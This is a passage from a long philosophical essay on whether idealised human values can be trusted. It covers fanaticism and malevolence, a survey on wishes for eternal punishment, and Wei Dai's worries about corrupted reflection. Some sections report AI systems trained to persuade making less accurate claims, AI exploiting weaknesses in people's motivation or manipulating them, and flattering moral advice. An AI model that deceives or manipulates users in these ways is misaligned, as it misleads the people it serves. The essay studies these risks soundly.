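Carlsmith's argument treats Stalin and a friend who likes pleasant illusions alike. David Althaus, who studies risks of extreme suffering, tries to identify the most dangerous human values. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he singles out malevolence and ideological fanaticism. He uses "malevolence" to mean personality traits such as sadism, psychopathy and spite. His examples of fanatical ideologies include Nazism, Stalinism and the religious fundamentalism of the Islamic State (ISIS).

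Althaus has two reasons for this choice. First, fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and treat doubters as evil, and some malevolent people are content as they are, so fanatics and malevolent people may both resist the reflection that should correct them. Second, both can place a positive value on harm. A selfish man who eats meat doesn't usually want pigs to suffer, and he might happily switch to painless meat if it were as cheap and tasted as good. A sadist wants the suffering itself, and a fanatic may think that justice requires it. Althaus expects this difference to matter more as technology improves, because people with more control over matter can make the universe fit what they want for its own sake, with fewer accidental effects.

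Some people with malevolent traits wish they could get rid of their cruel urges, while others look down on empathy as weakness. Yudkowsky's kind of idealisation would remove the cruelty of a sadist who was ashamed of it, as it removed Fred's plan to kill Steve, but it might make a proud sadist more determined. Althaus asks how many malevolent people would change if they could, but has no figure.

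Fanatics may also want to stay as they are. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion and doesn't help them to question or improve it. Althaus and several co-authors develop this worry in a 2026 study, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. CEV makes people more like the people they wish they were. This may not make everyone wiser and kinder, because a fanatic may wish he were more obedient and more zealous.

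In the study's thought experiment, a theocratic ruler who has overseen thousands of executions obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The question is whether an AI designed to serve his deepest wishes would tell him this or reshape the world to match his beliefs.

This example is a stronger objection to some procedures than to others. If the ruler directs his own reflection, as the thinker in Christiano's scheme does, he can refuse to open any book that might unsettle him. Yudkowsky's extrapolation doesn't need the ruler's permission, just as it doesn't need Fred's before giving him the box with the diamond. The order of the steps could still matter. A man who learns that his scripture is false may stop wishing to be more devout, but if the procedure makes him more devout first, he may be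 unable to learn that it is false.

The study acknowledges that an idealisation could enforce neutral learning. Some fanatics might even agree to it, because anyone certain of the truth should have nothing to fear from more knowledge. But fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe.

The same authors find a weakness in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers. Yudkowsky suggested that a group clever enough to build a safe superintelligence might also be humble enough to extrapolate everyone's values. But the group could steal the technology or adapt somebody else's, and then it wouldn't need the humility. Nazi Germany developed rockets and the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded.

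### What the historical record can show

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about both facts and morals;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
- a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

The most dangerous form of fanaticism needs high levels of all three traits. A "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi opinions but revised them in light of evidence, might be argued out of them. Hatred without willingness to use violence would stay inert. Strong conviction isn't enough to make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

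Althaus and his co-authors conclude that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The two exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers. They identified 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The worst ten account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent.

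They counted only intentional mass killing, because it reveals what the killers wanted. This required several debatable decisions. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, citing evidence that Stalin made it worse on purpose, but left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed a similar number. For three nineteenth-century cases, they used total deaths because the records were too poor to separate violence from hunger and disease. They split the Second World War into three entries. They excluded the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800.

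Different decisions would change the list, but probably not the broad finding. Adjusting for world population would add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. The Second World War, Stalin's and Mao's regimes, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought the Chinese state, together killed more than 100 million people however one groups them.

Some readers of the study suspected circular reasoning, since a list of deliberate killings might be bound to feature fanatics. One of the authors replied that people also kill deliberately for resources, strategy or personal power. That is a good answer, but the authors, who say they aren't historians, decided for themselves which killings were fanatical. An Indonesian sociologist raised the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, where an anti-communist purge encouraged by Western powers killed between 500,000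 and a million people. The author who replied attributed these deaths largely to fanatical anti-communism. This may be correct, but if the worst crimes in the name of any outlook count as its fanatical form, fanaticism will seem to cause most of the worst crimes whatever actually happened.

Another reader warned that concern for the very long run could also produce fanatics, because an almost infinite future might seem to justify anything done today. The study expresses the same concern. The warning applies to people who plan to fill the universe with the values they themselves would hold after reflection.

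### How many people want punishment without end

Most people have some retributive feelings, in that they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. They usually have a small number of serious offenders in mind and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. *Fanatical retributivism* is the view that large groups of wrongdoers deserve extreme or endless suffering. Althaus and his co-authors at first found it far-fetched that anyone would use advanced technology to inflict such suffering, so they ran a survey.

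They questioned 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084. They dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, gave an impossible age or didn't say that they had answered with complete honesty. To catch contradictions, they asked at separate points what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain for ever, and dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 per cent.

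The main result uses a conjunctive measure, which counts a respondent only if several answers agree. To count, a person had to do all of the following:

- agree, with at least 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, that people should create a hell for the evil if none existed;
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain;
- say that at least 1 per cent of humanity, or roughly 80 million people, deserves such pain for ever.

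The researchers repeated the calculation with two other statements in place of the one about hell.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should create one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

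The answers from Pakistan show why the researchers combined the questions. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of the others may have wanted hell only as a threat, or may not have read carefully. The measure also leaves out anyone who would torture only a few thousand of history's worst criminals for ever, because that is far less than 1 per cent of humanity.

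Random clicking alone can't explain the results. The question about duration had 11 options, so someone answering at random would meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time (3/7 × 1/11 × 0.99). Agreement with the statement about hell also correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several items about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but in the direction one would expect if the answers reflected people's views.

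The computer engineer Wei Dai found one of the published figures too extreme to believe. By his reading, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58 per cent of all people deserved eternal unbearable pain, and three other countries had similar results. He suspected that the researchers had mixed up their results or that many respondents had answered carelessly. The researchers replied that he had read a table covering 2,980 people, including inattentive respondents. In the sample that excluded them, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10 per cent or more.

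The corrected number was still open to doubt. Wei Dai pointed out that if filtering changed the Chinese figures so much, Chinese respondents had probably answered less carefully than the British and Americans, and some careless answers could have got through the filter. The researchers couldn't use response times to find those answers because they hadn't recorded how long people took over each question. They did report that the conjunctive result stayed much the same even when they removed every attention check.

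This offers only limited reassurance. If adding back the excluded people barely changed the result, they must have met the conditions about as often as everyone else, whereas random clicking would have met them only 4 per cent of the time. They may have held the same views as everyone else, or they may have tended to agree with statements and choose the end of a scale. People who passed the checks may have had the same tendency, and the check for contradictory percentages would catch only some of them.

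The comparison between countries is weaker still. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents passed the filters, the lowest rate of the six countries. Translation may have changed the meaning of the questions, and none of the samples was representative. The survey therefore doesn't support ranking the countries by cruelty, though it does support the claim that a noticeable minority in several of them will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire.

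### Indifference to animals and digital minds

Values can also do harm without anyone wanting it. According to Althaus and his co-authors, factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year and is arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. Hardly any of the people who pay for it want the animals to suffer. The same could happen to digital minds, meaning software that has experiences, if they ever exist, because people could copy them cheaply and might never notice that they were in pain.

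Althaus worries more about malice than indifference. He thinks most people care a little about animals, though not enough to give up meat, and he hopes technology will make it easier to be kind. A critic replied that technology can also make cruelty more profitable, as it did with factory farming. For example, if harsh treatment turned out to be the most effective way to make AIs obedient, selfish people would have a new reason to use it. Althaus agreed that technical progress doesn't reliably improve people's morals. He still thinks selfish people are easier to deal with than malicious ones, because altruists could pay them to use a slightly less efficient method that causes much less suffering, whereas it is much harder to pay someone to give up suffering they want for its own sake.

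Indifference is far more common than malice. One reader of the fanaticism study argued that the suffering of wild animals is already at least a thousand times worse than any ideological atrocity, and asked why a desire to kill enemies should shape the distant future more than a desire to preserve wild nature, suffering included, for its beauty. One of the authors answered that nature lovers would probably accept ecosystems without the suffering if somebody offered them. That may be true, but the offer would have to come from people who care about the suffering.

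Reflection would help with some of this. People who think fish feel nothing might change their habits if they learned otherwise. But many people already know that pigs suffer and eat them anyway, and learning more about pigs wouldn't necessarily make them care.

In 2023, the philosopher Adrià Moret therefore proposed *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, which would directly count the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds. Under Yudkowsky's version of CEV, a pig's interests count only to the extent that extrapolated humans care about pigs. Moret argues that his version would make astronomical amounts of suffering much less likely. It would also be more consistent in one respect. Yudkowsky's version includes small children, who can't negotiate or understand what is at stake, so it can't leave out animals merely for that reason.

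Supporters of ordinary CEV can say that including animals in the procedure is either unnecessary or presumptuous. If humans would care about animals after reflection, they can protect them or rewrite the procedure to include them. If they wouldn't, builders who include animals anyway are overruling humanity, which CEV was designed to avoid. The builders could also lose the support of people who would have accepted a plan limited to humans. But leaving animals out is also a moral choice by the builders, and the animals would be the ones harmed if it were wrong.

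It is also hard to say what a chicken would want if it knew more. A chicken that could follow a moral argument would have even less in common with the original than galaxy Joe has with Carlsmith. One could instead protect the interests chickens have now, such as avoiding pain. This seems workable as a limit on what others may do to chickens, but it gives little guidance on how to shape the universe.

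The most practical difficulty is how to weight different beings. If every sentient being has equal weight, animals will vastly outweigh humans, and anyone who can run a billion copies of a digital mind will gain a billion shares of influence. Counting only the minds that exist on a certain date would stop later copies from adding influence, but it would also exclude later minds that may have the most to lose. Weighting beings by how much they can feel would require a theory of consciousness that nobody has. Moret's proposal is therefore most convincing when it prohibits harm, since a ban on torturing digital minds would protect a billion copies without giving any of them a vote.

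### Whether knowledge would change these values

A defender of reflected values can reply that people want a hell because of what they believe. Someone who thinks God has ordained eternal punishment might stop wanting it if they learned that there is no God. Even if God exists, better knowledge might change their mind, because Christianity and Islam both reserve the judgement of souls for God, and a human attempt to build a hell would be blasphemy. The fanaticism study found no serious theologian who had ever recommended that humans build one.

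But the wish for endless suffering evidently doesn't depend on religion. The survey asked people to imagine that hell didn't exist, and some still wanted to create it. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet more Chinese than Pakistani respondents met all three conditions. The study also quotes the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who takes a compassionate view of human behaviour but admits to a fantasy in which Hitler suffers endless agony. He insists he would never act on it.

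The desire for punishment may depend on beliefs that could be false, such as the belief that evil people chose freely to be evil or can never change. The study rejects retributivism partly on the grounds that nobody has the kind of free will that could make anyone deserve to suffer. If that is right, and people would accept it on reflection, knowledge could remove much of the desire for punishment. But a person who accepted all this and still wanted revenge would not be making a factual mistake that more knowledge could correct.

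Defenders can also say that a questionnaire doesn't measure reflected values. A respondent in a hurry may treat a question about eternal torture as a chance to condemn evil people. The authors answer that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick as ticking a box. This is a serious worry about AI that does whatever its users currently ask, but it doesn't show what they would want after long reflection. Reflection wouldn't necessarily reduce support for eternal torture, though. Thomas Aquinas thought about these matters for most of his life and concluded that the blessed in heaven would rejoice at the punishment of the damned.

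Few fanatics hold power, which is more comforting. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. The paper's estimate for individual fanatics is much higher, at 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. This estimate is based mainly on surveys about support for violence, and the paper calls it highly uncertain.

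Which of these figures matters depends on the plan. If today's governments and companies decide the future, fanatics start with very little influence. The most inclusive plan counts everyone's values equally, as in CEV, and so gives fanatics influence in proportion to their numbers, which is many times more than they have now. Fanatics who are weak today could also still gain power later, since less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust.

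If each group received its own part of the universe, fanatics with only 1 per cent of it could create suffering on an astronomical scale. If everyone instead voted on a single plan, fanatics would probably lose, but they could use their votes or threats to bargain for concessions. Excluding them from the start would require somebody to decide who counts as a fanatic, and fanatics would want to make that decision themselves.

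Althaus and his co-authors suggest a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. This would restrict what people may do without restricting who takes part. Yudkowsky declined to write this kind of rule into CEV because he worried about programmers deciding for humanity. That worry is reasonable, but the rule leaves people free to pursue almost everything they value. People who sincerely believe in eternal punishment would lose something important to them, but far less than their victims would lose without the rule.

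### An experiment on retributive values

A better study could test whether the people who chose eternal punishment were careless, were mistaken about facts, or valued that punishment for its own sake. It would first repeat the survey with representative samples, then ask the same people again a month later, since careless respondents would often give different answers. Interviewers could also ask people to explain in their own words what "forever" and "unbearable" meant to them, and whether they wished they felt differently about punishment. Answers to the last question would show whether Lewis would count their wish for eternal punishment as one of their values.

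The researchers would then randomly assign those who gave stable answers to groups. One group could discuss evidence about why people commit terrible crimes and whether harsh punishment deters others. Another could consider a case with no God, no deterrent effect and no chance of reoffending. A third could study detailed accounts of what prolonged agony is like, and a fourth could hear the best arguments for retribution. A comparison group would discuss something unrelated. The study should include arguments on both sides, because one that only pushed people towards mercy would measure how persuadable they were.

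If the wish for eternal punishment weakened mainly in the groups that learned new facts or set the usual justifications aside, the wish probably rested on beliefs that idealisation could correct. If only the accounts of agony changed people's minds, the outcome of idealisation would depend on whether the procedure included vivid imagination. The people to worry about would be those who kept the wish whichever group they were in, and were glad to have it.

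This would be expensive but feasible. If 12 per cent of attentive respondents met the conditions, finding 300 such people would require about 2,500 attentive respondents. Only 35 per cent of the original sample passed the filters, so the researchers would need to recruit about 7,100 people. AI models could hold many of the conversations, as they did in a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand that durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A few weeks of discussion is still a very short idealisation. After another century, some people might give up a wish they had kept or return to one they had given up.

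## Checking whether the process of reflection can be trusted

People who start reflecting with decent values could still end up with bad ones, for example by bending to social pressure or falling for an irresistible but wrong argument. Wei Dai, who questioned the survey figures on eternal punishment, has been describing such failures since at least 2018. He worries most about people reflecting in a world full of capable AI, but several of his arguments would apply even without such AI.

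### Moral opinions as a way to gain status

In his 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, Dai wrote that AI researchers tend to imagine other people are like themselves, unsure about morality and willing to reason their way to better views. He thinks only a small minority are like this. Drawing on *The Status Game*, by the journalist Will Storr, he suggests that most people take their morals from groups in which they compete for respect. Each group decides what counts as virtue, and its members gain respect by displaying it.

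If so, people are rewarded for their moral opinions largely regardless of how well those opinions would survive scrutiny. Someone who points out a flaw in the group's creed loses respect. People also lose respect by admitting that they hold an opinion for status, which Dai thinks is why this side of morality gets so little attention. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for a related habit, in which people under social pressure publicly support what they privately reject. A society that seems to have reached agreement through reflection may only have discouraged people from disagreeing openly.

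Competition for status isn't always harmful. Scientists compete too, but mostly win respect with results their rivals can check. Moral opinions can't be checked this way, so a group's opinions can drift a long way before anything stops them.

Dai's example of such drift is China's Cultural Revolution, in which young radicals persecuted teachers, officials and anyone else they thought insufficiently revolutionary. He fears a similar upheaval during a long reflection, when humanity already knows how to build superintelligent AI but is holding back. The people in charge would be tempted to build it at once and lock in their own values. One critic answered that long-term trends, such as the end of slavery and the rejection of racism, resume after each upheaval. Dai replied that this doesn't help if an upheaval's leaders can lock in their values before it fades.

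*Beware Moral Fashion*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, also casts doubt on the trends. It argues that most recent moral change is probably fashion, because morals now change unusually fast while cultures have become unusually alike and face little competition. By contrast, fishers who copy whoever catches the most fish can correct their mistakes by looking at the size of the catch. The argument is a good reason not to treat every widespread change of opinion as progress. But the post judges norms by whether they help a society to thrive, and slavery passed that test for thousands of years.

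### Intuitions outside their range

Machine-learning systems often fail on data unlike their training data, a problem known as *distributional shift*. They can also fail on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In 2018, Dai asked why human values should be free of these weaknesses, since people also learned their values from a narrow range of experience. He suspects that our values give sensible answers in only a small fraction of possible situations.

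Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Dai asks whether you may switch the game off. You could save it first, but that may not help if you never intend to resume it. Perhaps you could recreate the same creatures later from a single stored number, or identical copies already live on other computers. Most people have no reliable gut feeling about such cases. Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, because it uses resources that could support better lives.

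One participant in the discussion took the opposite view, that reflection is dangerous and instinct guards against its mistakes. On this view, if someone's grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, he is right to trust his gut feeling that he shouldn't do it. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often, and later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other. This works when the two disagree and the person stops to find out why, but not when wishful thinking misleads both, or when he is so sure of his theory that he ignores his horror at what it implies.

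AI could make these failures more common even if it sincerely tries to help. An AI that looks for whatever a person would like best may find something that exploits a weakness in her motivation, as addictive games do. It could also offer her a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is worse, because it is easier than protecting someone from it. A manipulator can see whether his target has changed her mind and adjust his methods, while anyone protecting her has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Isolating her would keep manipulators out, but it would also stop her from learning.

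The comparison with machines has limits. Image classifiers can fail on pictures only slightly different from those they were trained on, whereas human reasoning has coped with cities, spacecraft and much else that our ancestors never saw. This is more reassuring about factual reasoning than about values, because an engineer can discover her mistake when a bridge collapses, but no similar failure reveals a wrong moral conclusion about creatures in a computer.

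A subjectivist also has trouble saying what would count as such a mistake, because he can call someone's new values corrupt only by comparing them with the result of a procedure he trusts more.

### Why longer thought may not be better thought

Dai uses *metaphilosophy* to mean the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable. Scientists understand fairly well why experiments lead them towards true beliefs. Philosophers have no comparable account of their own methods, so they can't show that another thousand years of reflection would bring anyone closer to the right answer.

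Dai pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, objections and replies. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore before they can trust a conclusion, and philosophers who have read the same part of it often disagree about what it shows. They also have to judge which branch to explore next. AI could expand the tree much faster, but it might pick poor branches or produce more than anyone could read. People would then be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions too.

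There may be no correct way of doing philosophy. One commenter argued that this would make the problem more urgent, because people would have to choose which methods they endorse before handing the work to smarter minds.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of his brief posts, Dai complains that AI safety researchers have treated these problems as easier than they are. One commenter replied that theoretical computer science has finally given people tools for making progress on them, and that every useful idea looks half-baked at first. Another objected that translating ethics into computer science removes whatever made people care about ethics. The first commenter is right that researchers would wait for ever for unassailable foundations, but relying on half-baked ideas is acceptable only while researchers can still take them back.

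Dai also thinks the vast majority of people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well. He offers no measurements to support this. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training makes moral judgement steadier.

In a 2012 study, researchers gave moral scenarios to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 people with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 people with neither. One scenario asks whether you may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Another asks whether you may push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios, and this affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everybody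 else's. The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether thinking harder would reduce the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

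A short delay in an online questionnaire is very different from years of study. A philosopher writing a book would probably compare the scenarios in both orders and notice that her opinion kept changing. But the result about principles matters for long reflection too, because people build on the principles they accept. Someone who adopts a principle because of which case she read first may use it to settle many later questions.

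### Whether AI would help people reflect

Dai expects AI to speed up technology and persuasion more than philosophy. Developers train AI on large amounts of good data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get. Tests show whether a program works, and listeners' reactions show whether they were persuaded, but philosophy has no such signal. Dai's post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares the task to drawing hands, which human artists also find difficult. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate science than to automate ethics. AI could even slow philosophy down, if it became better at making bad ideas sound plausible than at finding good ones.

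On the other hand, Dai notes that philosophers, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for experiments to finish, so AI that was good at philosophy might make it progress faster than science. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and will probably speed up its progress significantly.

The evidence on persuasion supports part of Dai's worry. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

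In an earlier study, published in 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 language models with 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

These experiments measured reactions to brief encounters, and someone with a year to check the claims might react differently. The loss of accuracy still matters for long reflection, because it shows that developers who reward an AI for changing minds may also lead it to make false claims. But persuasion can also correct errors, as it did when Costello, Pennycook and Rand used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

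The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives about 60 per cent odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they didn't, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans. He argues that humans became capable of philosophy as a side effect of selection for reproduction, so people who deliberately train AI to reason well should be able to do better. He places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

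Others have argued that Anthropic's model Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and better values than the US president or Elon Musk. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because the realistic alternative to AI advice is usually a busy politician's own judgement, not a careful long reflection. Dai replied by asking what Grok, the model made by Musk's own company, would tell Musk about philosophy, since a powerful person can choose an adviser who agrees with him.

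Ratings of AI moral advice are hard to interpret for the same reason. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. People would also like a skilled flatterer's advice, so these ratings show that they liked GPT-4o's advice but not that it was good.

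Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked at consistency instead. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran further studies. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question, which didn't happen with people. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the test remains useful because an adviser whose verdict depends on phrasing would be a poor guide for a long reflection, however impressive each answer sounded.

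AI could also cause trouble by making everyone think alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. They simulated the loop and examined records of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have happened because people used the new versions for different things, and less varied conversations don't show that values have become permanently fixed.

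### Training an AI philosopher

Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways of getting AI beyond the level of human philosophers. One is an escalating ladder. People often recognise good philosophy they couldn't have produced, so human philosophers could grade AIs on their reasoning rather than their conclusions. The best of these AIs would grade a slightly better generation, which would grade the next. The ladder fails if a generation can't recognise work better than its own. It could also fail without anyone noticing if the first graders reward an attractive style and each later generation makes it more attractive. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies couldn't keep the order of two cases from affecting their verdicts, so it would be risky to assume they grade reasoning purely on its merits.

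The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

This is a better test, because the graders don't have to recognise good philosophy. But it can only choose between rules that give different results on checkable questions. For example, Gibbard's coherent Caligula could forecast elections perfectly and still want everyone to suffer. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI might need to start with the right moral intuitions, and suggests trusting conclusions that very different methods agree on.

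### Protecting people from irresistible ideas

To make the danger more precise, we can call a set of values bad for a person if it is at most 1 per cent as good as the values she would reach through perfect reflection. We can call it viral if merely considering it gives her a more than 50 per cent chance of adopting it permanently. A *trap* is both bad and viral. If she considers five traps, and her chances of escaping each are independent, her chance of escaping them all is less than 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

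She can't refuse to consider new ideas, because she might then never come across the best ones. The best ideas are probably persuasive, so avoiding everything persuasive would exclude them too. She needs to distinguish good viral ideas from bad ones without considering either.

An AI could try to do this for her by simulating her hearing an argument, examining what happened inside the simulated brain, and warning her if the simulation was convinced for bad reasons. But someone has to tell the AI which reasons are bad, and nobody has a complete list of legitimate ways to change one's mind. A simulation this detailed might also be a person, as Yudkowsky feared, and the screening would then trap that person instead of the original.

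A simpler test would be whether the simulated woman could still be talked out of her new belief. This would catch some traps, but it would also flag sound convictions, since someone who has understood why slavery is wrong ought to be hard to talk out of that belief.

Cryptography offers a way to learn something about an idea without hearing it. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, Alice can convince Bob that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She might prove that her new value system has some property they both consider essential, without showing him the system. However, they would have to define the property precisely enough to prove it, which seems possible for a rule about computer code but very difficult for "respects human dignity". The value system could also have the property and still be terrible in other ways.

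People could instead agree to hear out only value systems that require their followers to keep listening to others. This would exclude openly dogmatic creeds, including those of fanatics who refuse to reflect at all. But a subtler value system could pass this test and still trap its followers, by encouraging them to listen while training them to find every rival ridiculous.

In 2018, Dai suggested protecting the people who reflect instead of filtering what they hear. They might be computer emulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment that manipulators couldn't reach. The AI would aim at whatever these people would decide, and treat the wishes of living people as evidence of what that decision would be. If living people became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on their wishes.

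Critics pointed out that sheltered people might misjudge situations they had never experienced. Christiano answers this kind of objection by saying that they could choose to have those experiences once they felt ready. The sheltered people might also favour their own interests over those of living people, or conclude that they were in a simulation and so behave differently. Whoever designed their environment would also influence what they came to value.

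### Running several reflections at once

Separate groups could reflect without contact and compare their results later. This helps most with accidental influences, such as the order in which people hear arguments, because each group can follow a different order. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each group has a 60 per cent chance of finding the right one, independently of the others. A majority of 101 groups would be right about 98 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each group's chance were 40 per cent.

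Having groups reflect separately removes random errors, but it makes shared errors look more convincing because the groups seem to have reached them independently. Groups of humans share a species and much of their history, and they might all consult the same AI. Agreement between humans and several differently trained AIs would be better evidence, though most AIs learn from human writing and so may share human errors.

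Groups also need contact to compare results, and that contact could let an idea that had taken over one group spread to the rest. The groups could instead keep their conclusions to themselves and bargain over resources. In an optimistic example, 100 groups try different methods, only 10 end up with good values, and trade still leaves those values 90 per cent satisfied across the universe. This works only if the other 90 groups want things that don't conflict much with good values and remain willing to trade.

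### Better thinkers and more time

Dai would prefer to pause AI development and use the time to enhance human intelligence. Cleverer people could follow longer arguments and might solve problems in metaphilosophy that no one has solved yet, but they could also become better at rationalising what they already wanted to believe. The designers of the enhancement would have to decide whether to increase only skill at abstract reasoning or also traits such as empathy, and their choice might change what the enhanced people valued. If the enhancement worked by selecting embryos, it would take decades because the children would have to grow up first.

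Dai expects that a sufficient AI pause would last several decades, because defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics have moved slowly. Some of his opponents would rather pause later, once AI is capable enough to help with the work, and one guessed that this would make a pause ten times as useful. Dai replies that by then AI may be much better at manipulation than at philosophy, and that an early pause would set a precedent and make later ones easier. He concedes that the best timing is unclear if people will tolerate only one short pause.

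This dispute depends partly on whether governments could sustain a pause. Even if they could, a plan to pause until AI is competent at philosophy needs a test of competence, and designing one is the same unsolved problem. A test might also miss crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed, which Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, calls "illegible problems". People would still compete for status during a long pause, and the upheaval Dai fears would have more time to occur.

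If no pause happens, he would prioritise making AI competent at high-level strategy over making it competent at philosophy, because good strategic advice could help people notice questions they are failing to ask. They would still need some reason to trust the advice.

### Signs that a reflection is going wrong

An observer can't compare the conclusions of reflection with the correct answers, but she can check whether they depend on things that shouldn't matter. She could give groups the same arguments in different orders and wordings, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, and repeat the test after months of discussion. If the order still affected the groups' conclusions, the extra time would not have fixed the problem.

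She could also slip in arguments with a known error of logic or statistics, some for popular conclusions and some for unpopular ones. Participants who accepted these about as readily as sound arguments would be responding to persuasiveness. Those who caught the errors only when they disliked the conclusion would be defending what they already believed. This test can't detect a mistaken moral premise, since the observer would have to know which premises are mistaken.

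Secret ballots would help reveal pressure to conform. A large gap between what people vote for in private and what they say in public would suggest that they were falsifying their preferences. A sudden loss of dissenters with no new argument to explain it would suggest the same. If separate groups came to agree only after they began talking to one another, or after they all adopted the same AI adviser, their agreement is weak evidence that they found the right answer.

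The most urgent warning sign would be if people concluded that they should stop listening to critics, or do something irreversible before hearing them. A good moral reform may forbid many things, as the abolition of slavery did, but its supporters don't have to stop anyone from questioning it. Shock at a conclusion is a poor warning sign on its own, because Yudkowsky's judge from 1800 would have been appalled by some of the best changes of the next two centuries.

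The observer could also be drifting without noticing. In a 2023 experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans moral advice from ChatGPT, and it influenced the Americans' judgements more than they realised. People taking part in the reflection should therefore write down at the start which outcomes they would regard as failures, and why, and leave the record with people who take no part. If the group later embraced one of those outcomes, it would have to explain to these outsiders what it had learned.

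## Estimating how much is lost when slightly wrong values are applied at cosmic scale

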